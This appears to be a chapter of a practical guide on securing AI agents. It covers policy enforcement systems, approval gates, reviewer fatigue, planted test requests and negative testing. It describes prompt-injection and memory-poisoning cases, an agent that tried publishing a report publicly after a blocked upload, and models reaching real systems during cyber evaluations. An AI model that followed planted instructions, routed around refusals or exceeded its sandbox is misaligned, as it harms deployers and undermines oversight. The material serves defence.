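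Salaries, identity numbers and bank details are stored and processed inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer's hardware that keeps its data separate from the rest of the system. The agent receives only a meaningless reference for each employee and a general reason for any problem, such as an expense claim above the daily limit. It can pass that claim to a person without learning what the employee earns. The hardware also checks every action against the credential, blocks any that the credential doesn't allow, and records each step in a log that nobody can alter without being detected.

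The case study describes the risk of a leak through the agent's context as "eliminated by design". This is reasonable for data the agent never receives, since no planted instruction can extract it from the agent. But the data still exists in the protected hardware and presumably in personnel records, where other attacks could reach it. The controls also depend on correct inputs. If somebody has replaced an employee's bank details with their own, the total stays the same and the transfer may pass every limit. The agent is supposed to cross-reference account details, but the case study doesn't describe how.

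Terminal 3 sells privacy technology, and the case study includes no count of blocked actions or payroll errors. A smaller company could get much of the benefit without special hardware. It could give the agent a login that expires after each pay run, set a transfer limit at the bank, and have ordinary payroll software do the calculations without showing the agent any salaries.

### Progent and AgentSpec

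Terminal 3 built its controls for one agent. In 2025, two research groups published general systems for writing rules for agents and enforcing them, and later researchers often compare their work with these systems.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. This is their rule for an agent that can transfer money:

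```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". When the agent is about to make a transfer, the software checks whether the recipient is a family member, and if not, it asks the user. A rule can instead stop the agent, run a predefined action, or have the model reconsider. The rule is easy to read, but it depends on "is_to_family_member", separate code that somebody has to write and keep up to date.

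Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on a simulated household robot. Without the rules, the robot carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in a category, such as pouring water on a laptop. With them, it carried out none in any of the ten categories, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. In a separate test on risky code, the rules flagged 333 programs, and the researchers judged 58 of them (17%) harmless. The researchers had written the code rules from the benchmark's descriptions of its risks, so the test provides little evidence about dangers that a rule writer hasn't foreseen.

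*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model writes a short policy based on the user's request. Ordinary software then checks every tool call against the policy and blocks anything that no rule allows. Suppose the user asks the agent to summarise recent emails and post the summary to their own Slack account. The policy allows the agent to read emails and send Slack messages to that account. If a planted instruction in one of the emails asks the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger, the software blocks the call because no rule allows sending email.

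The agent may learn partway through that it needs another tool, so the model can propose changes to the policy. A logic solver, a program that can prove whether one set of rules permits anything that another doesn't, compares the old and new versions. Software applies a narrower policy automatically, while a wider one needs approval. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, an automatic change from P to P′ must satisfy

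A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Only 6% of the proposed changes needed approval, so the user would not have to answer many questions.

Shi and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel, Slack and office tasks while exposed to planted text meant to redirect them. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agents still completed about as many useful tasks. In this test, the software approved every wider policy automatically, to imitate a careless user. With a careful person reviewing the policies, no attacks succeeded. On another benchmark, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

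*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that the system's guarantees depend on its policies being correct and complete, and that people often make mistakes when they write policies by hand.

### Their successors

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran their own system and Shi and colleagues' Progent against the same 949 AgentDojo attacks, both with GPT-4o. They also tested their system with a newer model, GPT-5.4. The table compares these results with the two 2025 papers:

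| System and test | Harmful actions that succeeded | Useful tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, household robot | Up to 79% in a category, then 0% | 58.6%, then 54.3% |
| Progent, its own test | 39.9%, then 1.0% | Roughly unchanged |
| Progent, in the AgentCap test | 45.6%, then about 5% | 73.6%, then 59.6% during attacks |
| AgentCap, GPT-4o | 45.6%, then 5.1% | 73.6%, then 74.9% during attacks |
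| AgentCap, GPT-5.4 | 33.2%, then 0% | 75.7%, then 75.0% during attacks |

Progent looks worse on both measures in the later test. That test included two travel tasks Shi and colleagues had left out, in which the planted text is meant to make the agent prefer a different but valid hotel. The model-written policies also often allowed only the values the model had predicted, so they blocked legitimate calls. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), where Progent used hand-written policies and a different model, it let no attacks through and completed about as many tasks as the paper's own system. Good hand-written policies may therefore matter more than the choice between these systems.

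Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also wrote their policies by hand. They finished them before the test and didn't tailor them to particular attacks, but they had access to the benchmark's list of user tasks, whereas a company has to write its rules without knowing what users will request later. They ran each test only once. When there were no attacks, their system reduced the share of tasks completed by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. Some of the remaining attacks succeeded even though the software enforced the policy correctly, because the policy didn't protect a particular piece of information.

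In a harsher test, *Bounded Agents* simulated a model that an attacker fully controls, and only 18 of 609 attacks (3.0%) got past the enforcement. This result is encouraging because it doesn't depend on the model resisting the attacks.

An agent can score high on safety and still complete few tasks. In five runs on airline tasks, *Soteria* (2026) recorded no rule violations, but the agent completed only 50.8% of the tasks within the rules. With more planning attempts, it completed 60.0%. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, concludes that blocking unsafe actions doesn't by itself lead to safely completed tasks. An agent that receives a refusal has to find a permitted alternative, and some just repeat the same request. In one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, the same check kept blocking the small model, which failed all five times.

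All of these figures come from benchmarks, so a deployer can't use them to work out how many incidents the same rules would prevent in its own business.

### What fixed rules miss

Suppose an employee in the personnel department asks an agent for a colleague's home address to use in a private quarrel. The employee and the agent are both allowed to read personnel files, and the request is well formed, so every check passes. Fixed rules miss this misuse because the action is permitted and only the purpose is wrong.

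A declared purpose doesn't solve the problem. In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's system, the model supplies the purpose, so they don't treat it as evidence of good intent. A company can do better by tying the purpose to something software can look up. For example, the personnel system might release a colleague's address only if a manager has assigned this employee an open case involving that colleague. *NOMOS* (2026) follows a similar principle. Its automatically generated gates rely on tool results and the user's messages but never on the agent's own claims.

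Rules can't catch a wrong choice when every option is allowed, so Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that trick an agent into favouring one valid product over another. Rules on tool calls also can't stop an agent from giving a customer false information, since it can do that without using a tool. *ToolGuardian* (2026) notes that a deterministic rule can itself be wrong, as the baggage check was 40 times.

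A second language model can be a better check when the decision depends on meaning, as in IMDA's example of harmful content or when judging whether a customer has agreed to a change. "Fine, go ahead" and "fine, forget it" share a word but need opposite responses, and neither reply appears in the arguments of the tool call.

*PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) uses a model to check the whole conversation against the company's policy and give the agent feedback on what is missing. It raised the share of airline tasks that an agent completed in all four attempts by 12 percentage points with GPT-5.4, 6 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also caught more violations than checks on individual arguments did, while blocking less. *PolicyGuide* (2026), by the same researchers, uses a model to track the whole procedure and suggest the next permitted step. On telephone and internet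 support tasks, which involve long procedures, the share completed in all four attempts rose from 19% to 61%.

These are large gains, but a model-based check makes mistakes, and when harmful actions are rare, most of the actions it flags can be harmless. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful, and the checking model catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It will catch 9 harmful actions and flag about 200 harmless ones, so if the software blocks everything flagged, it will block about 22 legitimate actions for each harmful one. If fixed rules settle all but 500 of the actions, and those 500 include all the harmful ones, the model checks only those and raises about 10 false alarms.

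Fixed rules should run first, and the model should handle what they can't decide. The model should never be able to overrule a fixed prohibition. In Shi and colleagues' system, a company can set permanent rules that come before the model-written policy, and no policy written later can allow a call that those rules forbid.

### What frameworks supply and what the deployer adds

Most developers build agents with a framework, ready-made software that runs the loop of choosing a tool, calling it and reading the result. LangChain, one of the most widely used, lets a developer insert code at fixed points in the loop, including just before a tool call. Wang and colleagues built their system on these points, and Shi and colleagues provide an add-on for LangChain and another for OpenAI's Agents SDK. The developer still has to add a check to the framework.

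According to Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification covers how an agent gets access to a server and how the server verifies the agent's access token. It doesn't standardise checks on each call's purpose, on where a recipient's name came from, or on which permissions are dangerous together. An agent with a valid token for a payment server can therefore request any payment the server itself accepts.

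Finished products often include more controls. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, can read files freely by default but needs approval to edit them or run commands. Its users can also set rules that allow outside tools, block them or make the agent ask first. OpenClaw came with permissive settings and few security controls, so IMDA tells deployers to tighten its configuration before using it. Two companies that say they "use an AI agent with access controls" may therefore still have very different amounts of work to do.

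In most cases, the deployer has to supply whatever depends on its own business:

- the limits themselves, such as a payment ceiling or a list of approved vendors
- a separate login for each agent, with permissions no wider than its task and its user require
- a decision about which sources the agent may trust for sensitive details such as a payee's account
- separate test and live systems, with backups that the agent can't delete
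- a default for when a check fails or an approver doesn't answer
- a log outside the agent's control, and a person who reads the refusals

A company that buys a finished agent may not be able to change its code. For this situation, Shi and colleagues offer a version of their system that runs as a separate service between the agent and its external tools. It can't check tools built into the agent, because calls to those tools never pass through the service. The company should ask the vendor to list the built-in tools and switch off any the agent doesn't need. If the vendor can't switch off a tool that deletes files, the company should assume in its risk assessment that the agent can delete every file its login can reach.

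## Designing human approval that catches errors

A company can require approval for the right actions and still have an approval step that catches no errors. Suppose an agent that pays suppliers' invoices reads an email saying that a supplier has changed banks. Company policy is to keep a human in the loop, so the agent asks the finance department to approve "an update to supplier details". An employee there clicks "approve" between two meetings, and the next payment of EUR 40,000 goes to a fraudster.

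The policy left at least five things open. The company might settle them like this:

| Question | Answer for this gate |
|---|---|
| Which action? | Replacing a supplier's bank account in the payment system |
| Who reviews it? | An accounts clerk who knows this type of fraud and has the supplier's phone number from the contract |
| What does the clerk see? | The old and new accounts, the email that asked for the change, and the payments due this week |
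| How much time is there? | Four working hours to answer, and no more than ten such requests per clerk a day |
| What if nobody answers? | The old account stays, the software holds payments to that supplier, and the request goes to a deputy |

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys approval mechanisms and compares them on six points: what the person approves, how much one approval covers, what triggers the request, which answers are possible, how the design limits fatigue, and how much information it shows. The list omits who reviews the request and what happens if nobody answers, and a deployer can easily forget both.

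IMDA also recommends keeping approval requests short and making the risk clear, without long logs or raw data. A yes or no is enough for opening a database, but a reviewer may need to edit a complicated plan before the agent starts. For high-risk actions, the company can require a written reason with each answer, which at least makes it harder to click through requests quickly.

### CodeBuddy and X0PA

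By default, Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy can read files freely but needs approval to edit them, make network requests, or run shell commands (typed instructions to the computer's operating system). Approval for edits lasts one session, while approval for a shell command is permanent for the project or command. Engineers can loosen these settings for a prototype and tighten them for a project that can reach passwords or live systems.

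Approval for shell commands lasts longest, which seems odd because a shell command can do far more damage than an edit. This is probably for convenience, since an engineer may run the same test command thirty times a day. But the effect of a command can change when the code it runs changes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. A permanent approval would also let next week's version of the script run.

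CodeBuddy partly addresses this problem by monitoring for suspicious commands, and it can ask for approval again even if the engineer has already approved something similar. In IMDA's example, a developer has allowed a command that downloads a documentation page. The agent later proposes the same download with an added command that writes an unexpected file, and CodeBuddy requires fresh approval. This works when the change is visible in the command, but it would be harder to spot a change inside a script if the command that runs it stayed the same.

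CodeBuddy also explains complicated commands in plain language. One of them is a single line that exports a database with `mysqldump`, compresses the result, and builds a file name from the date. According to the explanation, the agent will save a full, compressed backup of the database in the backup folder, with today's date in the name. The engineer will have to enter the database password, and the original database will not change. This is much easier to judge than the command. The explanation also describes the operation as read-only, which is true of the database but leaves out that the command creates a second copy of all the data. If the database holds customer records, that copy could be a problem, and the reviewer should know who can open the backup folder.

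X0PA, which sells recruitment software, requires human approval for decisions instead of individual commands. Recruiters and hiring managers keep control of stages such as shortlisting and final selection. They see a matching score and the reasons for the ranking, and can override the agent. X0PA also trains them to recognise likely mistakes, such as a misread career path or an uncertain score for a candidate with little recorded history.

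An engineer using CodeBuddy may answer dozens of small questions a day, while a recruiter using X0PA answers a few large ones and has a better chance of thinking about each. But if the agent ranks 400 applicants and the recruiter studies only the top 20, she won't see a strong candidate whom the agent ranked 212th because it misread a career break. Showing her ten random applications from below the cut would give her some chance of noticing such mistakes. The case studies report no error rates for either product, so they are useful mainly as examples of design.

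### How people answer Claude Code

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted 93% of its permission prompts in the company's earlier data, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to requests because there are so many, appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch.

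Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. The users who rejected only 3% of individual permission requests rejected 39% of the agent's plans. They do object when they have something to think about, although people also reject plans for reasons of taste.

Many users avoid permission questions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, often one broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

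Anthropic also tested whether people catch a bad request. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

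The company compared the testers with auto mode, in which a language model checks each action and blocks the dangerous ones. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only 6 that auto mode had let through, so using both would have stopped 943.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default for most of its subscribers, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them, so an engineer looking after her own company's database may well do better.

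Auto mode did somewhat worse on real mistakes, missing 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had overstepped during actual work, according to Anthropic. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Auto mode blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is sensible, but the experiment suggests that such a review needs more than a standard permission prompt.

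### Why careful people miss errors

Many developers who carefully review an agent's code still approve some of its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%. Developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%). The survey doesn't show why, but it gives little reason to expect a warning email about the risks to help.

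Even people who do look can miss many errors. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden defect. The code passed the automatic checks, which the programmers knew covered only basic functions. They found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). For 34 of the 43 defects they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. A company therefore learns very little by asking reviewers whether they are sure.

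Automation bias gets worse when correcting an error takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. An approval gate has the same problem if approving takes one click but rejecting opens a form with six fields.

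Some approvals also require knowledge that the reviewer doesn't have. When no competent reviewer is available, a hard limit on the agent is better than asking for approval. Anthropic decided that office workers using its Cowork product shouldn't have to judge shell commands, so the product runs the agent's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can reach only the folders the user has shared.

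### What to show the reviewer

An approval request can look harmless because the problem arose several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Planted text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, and the request doesn't show what the report contains.

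Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers decide on 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each person used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
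| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The fourth screen included a sentence explaining that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It didn't label this a violation, so the reviewer still had to compare it with the user's limits. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from arranging it better is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the effect could plausibly range from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Reviewers using the best screen still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

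A clearer screen can also make people overconfident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record that an agent shows its user. The new version helped their 12 participants find errors faster, but their judgements were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error. In an earlier test with the original version, one participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, but the basket contained only two.

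The screen should therefore show the state of the system as well as the agent's description of it. For the change of bank account, software could use the payment system and the mail server to give the clerk facts to act on: "This replaces the account used for the last 31 payments. The request came from an address first seen today."

### Override rate and response time

As the earlier example of the recruiter showed, the override rate that IMDA recommends tracking means little unless the company knows how often the agent is wrong. A clerk who rejects 4 of 200 requests, a rate of 2%, may be careless or may have a good agent. The rate depends on three things:

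override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

Here e is the share of requests that are wrong, d is the share of wrong requests that the reviewer rejects, and f is the share of correct requests that she rejects. If f is zero, a reviewer who catches every error rejects 2% of requests from an agent that is wrong 2% of the time. A reviewer who catches a tenth of errors also rejects 2% of requests if the agent is wrong 20% of the time, but she approves 36 wrong requests out of every 200 she reviews.

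The company can learn more from a sudden change in the clerk's rate than from its level. If the rate falls from 8% to 2% in a month when nobody changed the agent, somebody should look at what she has been approving.

Response time, IMDA's other indicator, is also ambiguous. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, but the longer time probably includes fixing the code. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people with the time-ordered log took longer than those with the better-arranged screen and still approved more unsafe requests. Response time is most useful for finding approvals given too quickly for the reviewer to have done the checks, such as a four-second approval when the reviewer had to compare two account numbers and phone a supplier.

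IMDA also suggests using data analysis to find reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from the norm. This can reveal someone who has stopped reading, but only if the others are still reading. If seven of eight clerks approve every request in three seconds, the analysis would flag the clerk who still reads them.

### Planting requests that should fail

A company can measure d directly by planting requests that it knows are wrong. Suppose it mixes 20 of them into the clerk's normal work over two months, and she rejects 14. Her detection rate is 14/20, or 70%.

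If a clerk catches 14 of 20 fake bad requests, the 95% confidence interval for her catch rate runs from about 48% to 85%, so she may be missing half of the bad requests or only one in seven. If she had caught 140 of 200, the interval would be about 63% to 76%, but few companies will want to write 200 convincing fakes to test one clerk.

Even a rough catch rate helps the company interpret the 4 rejections. If all 4 were correct and she catches 70% of errors, there were probably about 6 bad requests among the 200, and about 2 got through. At a catch rate of 48%, about 4 got through, and at 85%, about 1. The uncertainty is wider than this range because 4 is also a small number, but the company can largely rule out the case in which 36 bad requests got through.

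The average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose 10 of the planted requests contained a wrong amount and 10 contained a fraudulent bank account. The clerk could score 14 by catching every wrong amount and only 4 of the fraudulent accounts. If her colleagues miss the same accounts, the screen is a more likely cause than the clerks. The company also has to check how many good requests she rejects, because a reviewer who refuses everything would score 20 out of 20.

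The planted requests must be harmless if someone approves them. In Anthropic's experiment, the software changed only the text on the screen, so approving the dangerous command never ran it. In a payment system, software outside the agent would similarly need to recognise the planted request and cancel it after someone approves it.

Timing affects the score too. Programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed a correct task between the visible failure and the defect. The samples are very small, but they suggest that a visible failure sharpens attention only briefly. If the company plants five bad requests in one afternoon and reveals each one immediately, it will probably overestimate how alert the clerk is on an ordinary day. It should spread them out at random and put some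 at the end of long shifts.

Telling reviewers afterward how they did may also improve their work. The same programmers caught 28% of the hidden defects in the first half of the study and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. Practice could explain some of the improvement.

### Fewer gates or broader review

If attention runs out, a company may catch more errors by asking about fewer actions. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day, 10 of them wrong. A clerk who reviews all 200 and catches 20% of the errors stops 2. The company then limits review to the 40 requests that send money or data outside, which contain 8 of the errors. If she now catches 60% of those, she stops about 5. Narrower review catches more errors when

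s × d₁ > d₀

where s is the share of errors that still reach her, d₁ is her detection rate with fewer requests, and d₀ is her rate when she reviews everything. In this example, she needs to catch more than 25% of the errors she sees. The figures are invented, but planted requests would give the company its own.

Evidence is mixed on whether fewer requests make people more careful. The decline over long sessions in Anthropic's experiment suggests that they do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this more directly in the experiment mentioned earlier. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, each supervised 18 everyday actions, 7 of which, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for.

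| Who decided | Average number of prompts | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model first, then the participant for doubtful actions | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Rules that the participant wrote in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The model sent all 7 overreaching actions to the participants, who blocked no more of them than people who answered every prompt. But 18 prompts in about two minutes may be too few to tire anyone. The written rules did worst mainly because participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which only postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

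A technical limit can remove many approval requests without relying on anyone's attention. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that running Claude Code in an isolated environment cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. The agent could work freely inside the boundary and needed approval only to cross it. A company should be more cautious about removing requests because of past answers. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference, so a tenth "yes" in a row is a poor reason to make an approval permanent.

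The remaining gates have to come before the harm. In late 2025, most agents asked for confirmation only at the end of a task, according to *When Should Users Check?* (2025). That works for a draft report but is too late for a payment that has already gone out. Reviewers seem to give more thought to a gate at the plan, but they can't see what the agent will read along the way. For a long task with a serious final step, it makes sense to have one gate at the plan and another just before the money or data leaves, where the reviewer can see the relevant history.

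Broader review can still catch errors that approval gates miss, because people place gates where they expect trouble. The support agent's 400 mistaken refunds of EUR 50 each would have passed any gate for large payments. A company that cuts back on approvals should spend some of the time saved reviewing a random sample of the actions the agent took without approval.

### When nobody answers

If the approver doesn't respond, the gate should normally refuse the action. If silence counted as consent, the change of bank account would go through whenever the clerk was ill, and an attacker could exploit this by sending the email on a Friday evening. IMDA also makes refusal the default when the agent attempts something new that no approval policy covers.

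Refusal can also cause problems. A supplier that really has changed banks will wait for its money, and a quotation may expire over a weekend. The company can reduce these problems by naming a deputy and setting a deadline that fits the action, but the deadline should still leave the reviewer time to phone the supplier. The exception is an action that can't wait, such as the one-hour block on suspicious logins described earlier, which a reviewer can extend or cancel afterwards.

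The agent also needs instructions for what to do after a refusal. Anthropic describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An agent whose request has expired might likewise try another route to the same result, such as creating a new supplier record with the new account number. The payment software should block every route to that result until someone answers the request. Claude Code's auto mode brings in the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, or stops the program if there is no user to ask.

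The log should record an expired request as expired, not as rejected. Otherwise, if 50 requests expire while a clerk is on holiday, they will count as rejections and inflate her override rate.

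## Testing controls and showing that they still work

If the clerk doesn't answer, the payment software should keep the supplier's old bank account. The company can check this by having the agent request a change while the clerk is away, then looking up the account number in the payment system. Every control should get a test like this before launch, because a control can be switched on in the settings and still fail to block anything.

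### Attempting each forbidden action

IMDA's *Case Study* (2026) on deploying OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, recommends "deliberate negative tests". The tester gives the agent a realistic task that needs a file or application it isn't allowed to use, and checks that it can't get around the restriction. IMDA also advises deployers to set the pass and fail criteria before deployment. Otherwise, a team facing a launch date may decide that a surprising result is good enough.

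For the purchasing agent, the tests might look like this:

| Forbidden action | Test | The control passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering from an unapproved vendor | Ask for paper from a vendor that is not on the list | The ordering system creates no order and logs the attempt |
| Spending more than EUR 5,000 without approval | Request two orders of EUR 3,000 from one vendor on the same day | The software sends the first and holds the second |
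| Reading payroll records | Ask the agent to base a furniture budget on staff salaries | The payroll system rejects the agent's login |
| Sending data outside the company | Have the agent's code contact a test server on the internet | The server receives nothing |

The tester should look at the ordering system and the server, not the agent's reply. Koch cites research in which models' refusals in text did not reliably carry over to their tool calls, so an agent could write that it can't place an order and place it anyway.

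If the model actually declines to look up salaries, it never uses the login, so the test doesn't show whether the payroll system would have rejected that login. The tester should therefore also send the forbidden request straight to the tool with the agent's login, bypassing the model. The tests should also include permitted actions, such as an order for EUR 4,900, because software that blocked everything would still pass three of the table's four rows.

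### Isolation that nobody had checked

IMDA warns that other underlying settings may stop a system from enforcing a network isolation policy. The last row of the table therefore matters even though the company has presumably configured the network already.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The incidents happened during Anthropic's own cybersecurity evaluations, not customer deployments, and the models ran without the cyber safeguards included in the released products. In each exercise, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. It was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left internet access open.

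Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the exercises. Neither company knew the connection was open. Anthropic had also largely relied on the environment's configuration as its only layer of defence, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Trying to reach an outside server from inside each environment would probably have exposed the fault in a few minutes.

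Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to verify that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation. It also asks them to let the model try to escape under close supervision, preferably inside a second isolated environment. Anthropic also wants them to confirm that each exercise can be solved, because agents often look for other routes when a target is offline. A monitor should end any run that leaves its permitted scope.

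Anthropic recommends writing "You should not access the internet" in the prompt rather than "You do not have internet access". If the connection is open by mistake, the first sentence still applies, but the second is false, and a model that relies on it may treat a real company's server as part of the exercise.

A deployer can make the same mistake with lower-stakes software, such as the purchasing agent. If the agent's test environment still connects to a vendor's live ordering system, the vendor will deliver any chairs the agent orders during a test. Before testing the agent, somebody should place an order by hand in the test environment and confirm with the vendor that the order never arrived.

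### Tool calls, escalation and whole tasks

An agent can obey every prohibition and still do its job badly. IMDA recommends testing whether the agent completes the task, follows procedure, calls its tools correctly and handles errors. A tester would check that the purchasing agent requests twenty chairs, not two thousand, reads the current contract before comparing quotes, and doesn't invent a price when the catalogue is offline. Software can check the tool calls exactly, but a person or another model has to judge the reasoning between them.

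The tests should cover every step, because an agent can place the correct order even after making a mistake along the way, such as emailing one vendor's confidential quote to another. If several agents share the work, the team should test them both separately and together, and check how the others behave when an attacker controls one of them.

Approval gates need their own tests. In IMDA's example, a user asks OpenClaw to "clean up the folder", and the agent should show what it plans to delete and wait for approval. The tester should refuse approval and check that the files are still there, then repeat the test and let the approval request expire. It makes sense to trigger the same gate at the start of a task and again after fifty steps, in case it depends on a prompt instruction that the model has stopped following by then.

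Some attacks develop over more than one session. IMDA describes two planted notes that an agent stores in its memory on separate occasions. One is advice to gather all relevant data in one place when preparing a financial report, and the other is advice to export any such collection to an outside backup. Each looks harmless, but together they cause the agent to leak the company's financial data the next time somebody asks for a report. A tester who clears the memory after every run will miss this attack, so some tests should plant text in one session and look for its effects in a later one.

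*AI Agents* (2026), from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA), summarises about four months of realistic trials with Google that began in August 2025. The agents worked through a computer's screen, as a person would. In one trial, the testers planted inactive pages, filler text and wrong addresses on government websites, and the agent identified them.

The other two trials found more problems. One agent tested the safety of chatbots and handled various languages and formats well, but IMDA reports that it struggled to copy long answers accurately because it worked from screenshots. When testers built a malicious chatbot whose replies contained instructions, the agent sometimes followed those instructions and visited arbitrary web addresses. Restricting the agent to a list of permitted sites would have blocked these visits.

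The third agent helped people apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, it included personal details that the application didn't need. Its logged reasoning showed that it sometimes considered the details relevant and sometimes assumed it had to use everything it had received. A test that only checked whether the agent completed the form would have missed the unnecessary details. Neither summary gives failure rates, so the trials are more useful for deciding what to test than for measuring how safe such agents are.

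### Koch's five criteria

Passing tests doesn't establish that a control is good. Koch proposes five criteria for judging a control but hasn't yet applied them to a working system. The repaired spending rule, which holds any order that would take unapproved spending with a vendor above EUR 5,000 in 24 hours, is a convenient example.

Koch first asks whether the control keeps the meaning of the original objective. The company wanted somebody with authority to answer for large spending. A three-year lease at EUR 1,500 a month commits the company to EUR 54,000, but the rule would let the lease through if the software counted only the first payment. A test written from the rule would miss this, because the rule works as written. Somebody has to go back to the objective and think of large commitments that don't look like large orders.

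The accuracy of the control's interventions is easier to measure. Suppose the team runs the rule on 1,000 past orders, and a manager decides it should have held 40 of them. The rule holds 50 orders, including 36 of the 40. Its precision, the share of holds that were justified, is 36/50, or 72%. Its recall, the share of problem orders it caught, is 36/40, or 90%.

To cover action sequences, the team should test more than one action at a time. It should split a purchase across two orders, across two agents, and between an agent and a helper that the agent has started. It should also repeat the split with one part before midnight and the other after.

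The fourth criterion is how much the control interferes with useful work. The rule held 14 orders unnecessarily, and at ten minutes each, a manager would spend two hours and twenty minutes on them. The delay could cost more if a quote expired. Koch warns that people will bypass a safety control that makes a system unusable, so the team should also look for purchases that employees have started making without the agent.

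The evidence should be complete enough for an outsider to tell which rule fired, whether the check ran, and who was responsible for the decision. The team can test this by giving a colleague from another department ten order numbers and asking them to explain each one.

Koch would also ask whether the control is in the right layer. A filter that catches every attempt to read payroll data might score well on all five criteria, but an agent with no payroll login wouldn't need the filter.

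### What a clean record proves

Suppose the agent gets through 100 tests without a failure. Its true failure rate could still be well above zero. If the rate is ε and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − ε)ⁿ. The highest rate that the tests can't rule out with 95% confidence is the solution to

(1 − ε)ⁿ = 0.05

which is roughly 3/n, the rule used earlier for moving actions between tiers. The exact bounds are:

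| Tests without a failure | The true failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row comes from *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), which criticises giving an agent more freedom after ten clean approvals. It also points out that even a low failure rate per action can make failures likely over many actions. If the true rate is 0.5%, which about 600 clean tests would just fail to rule out, 1,000 unattended actions will produce five failures on average, with a 99.3% chance of at least one.

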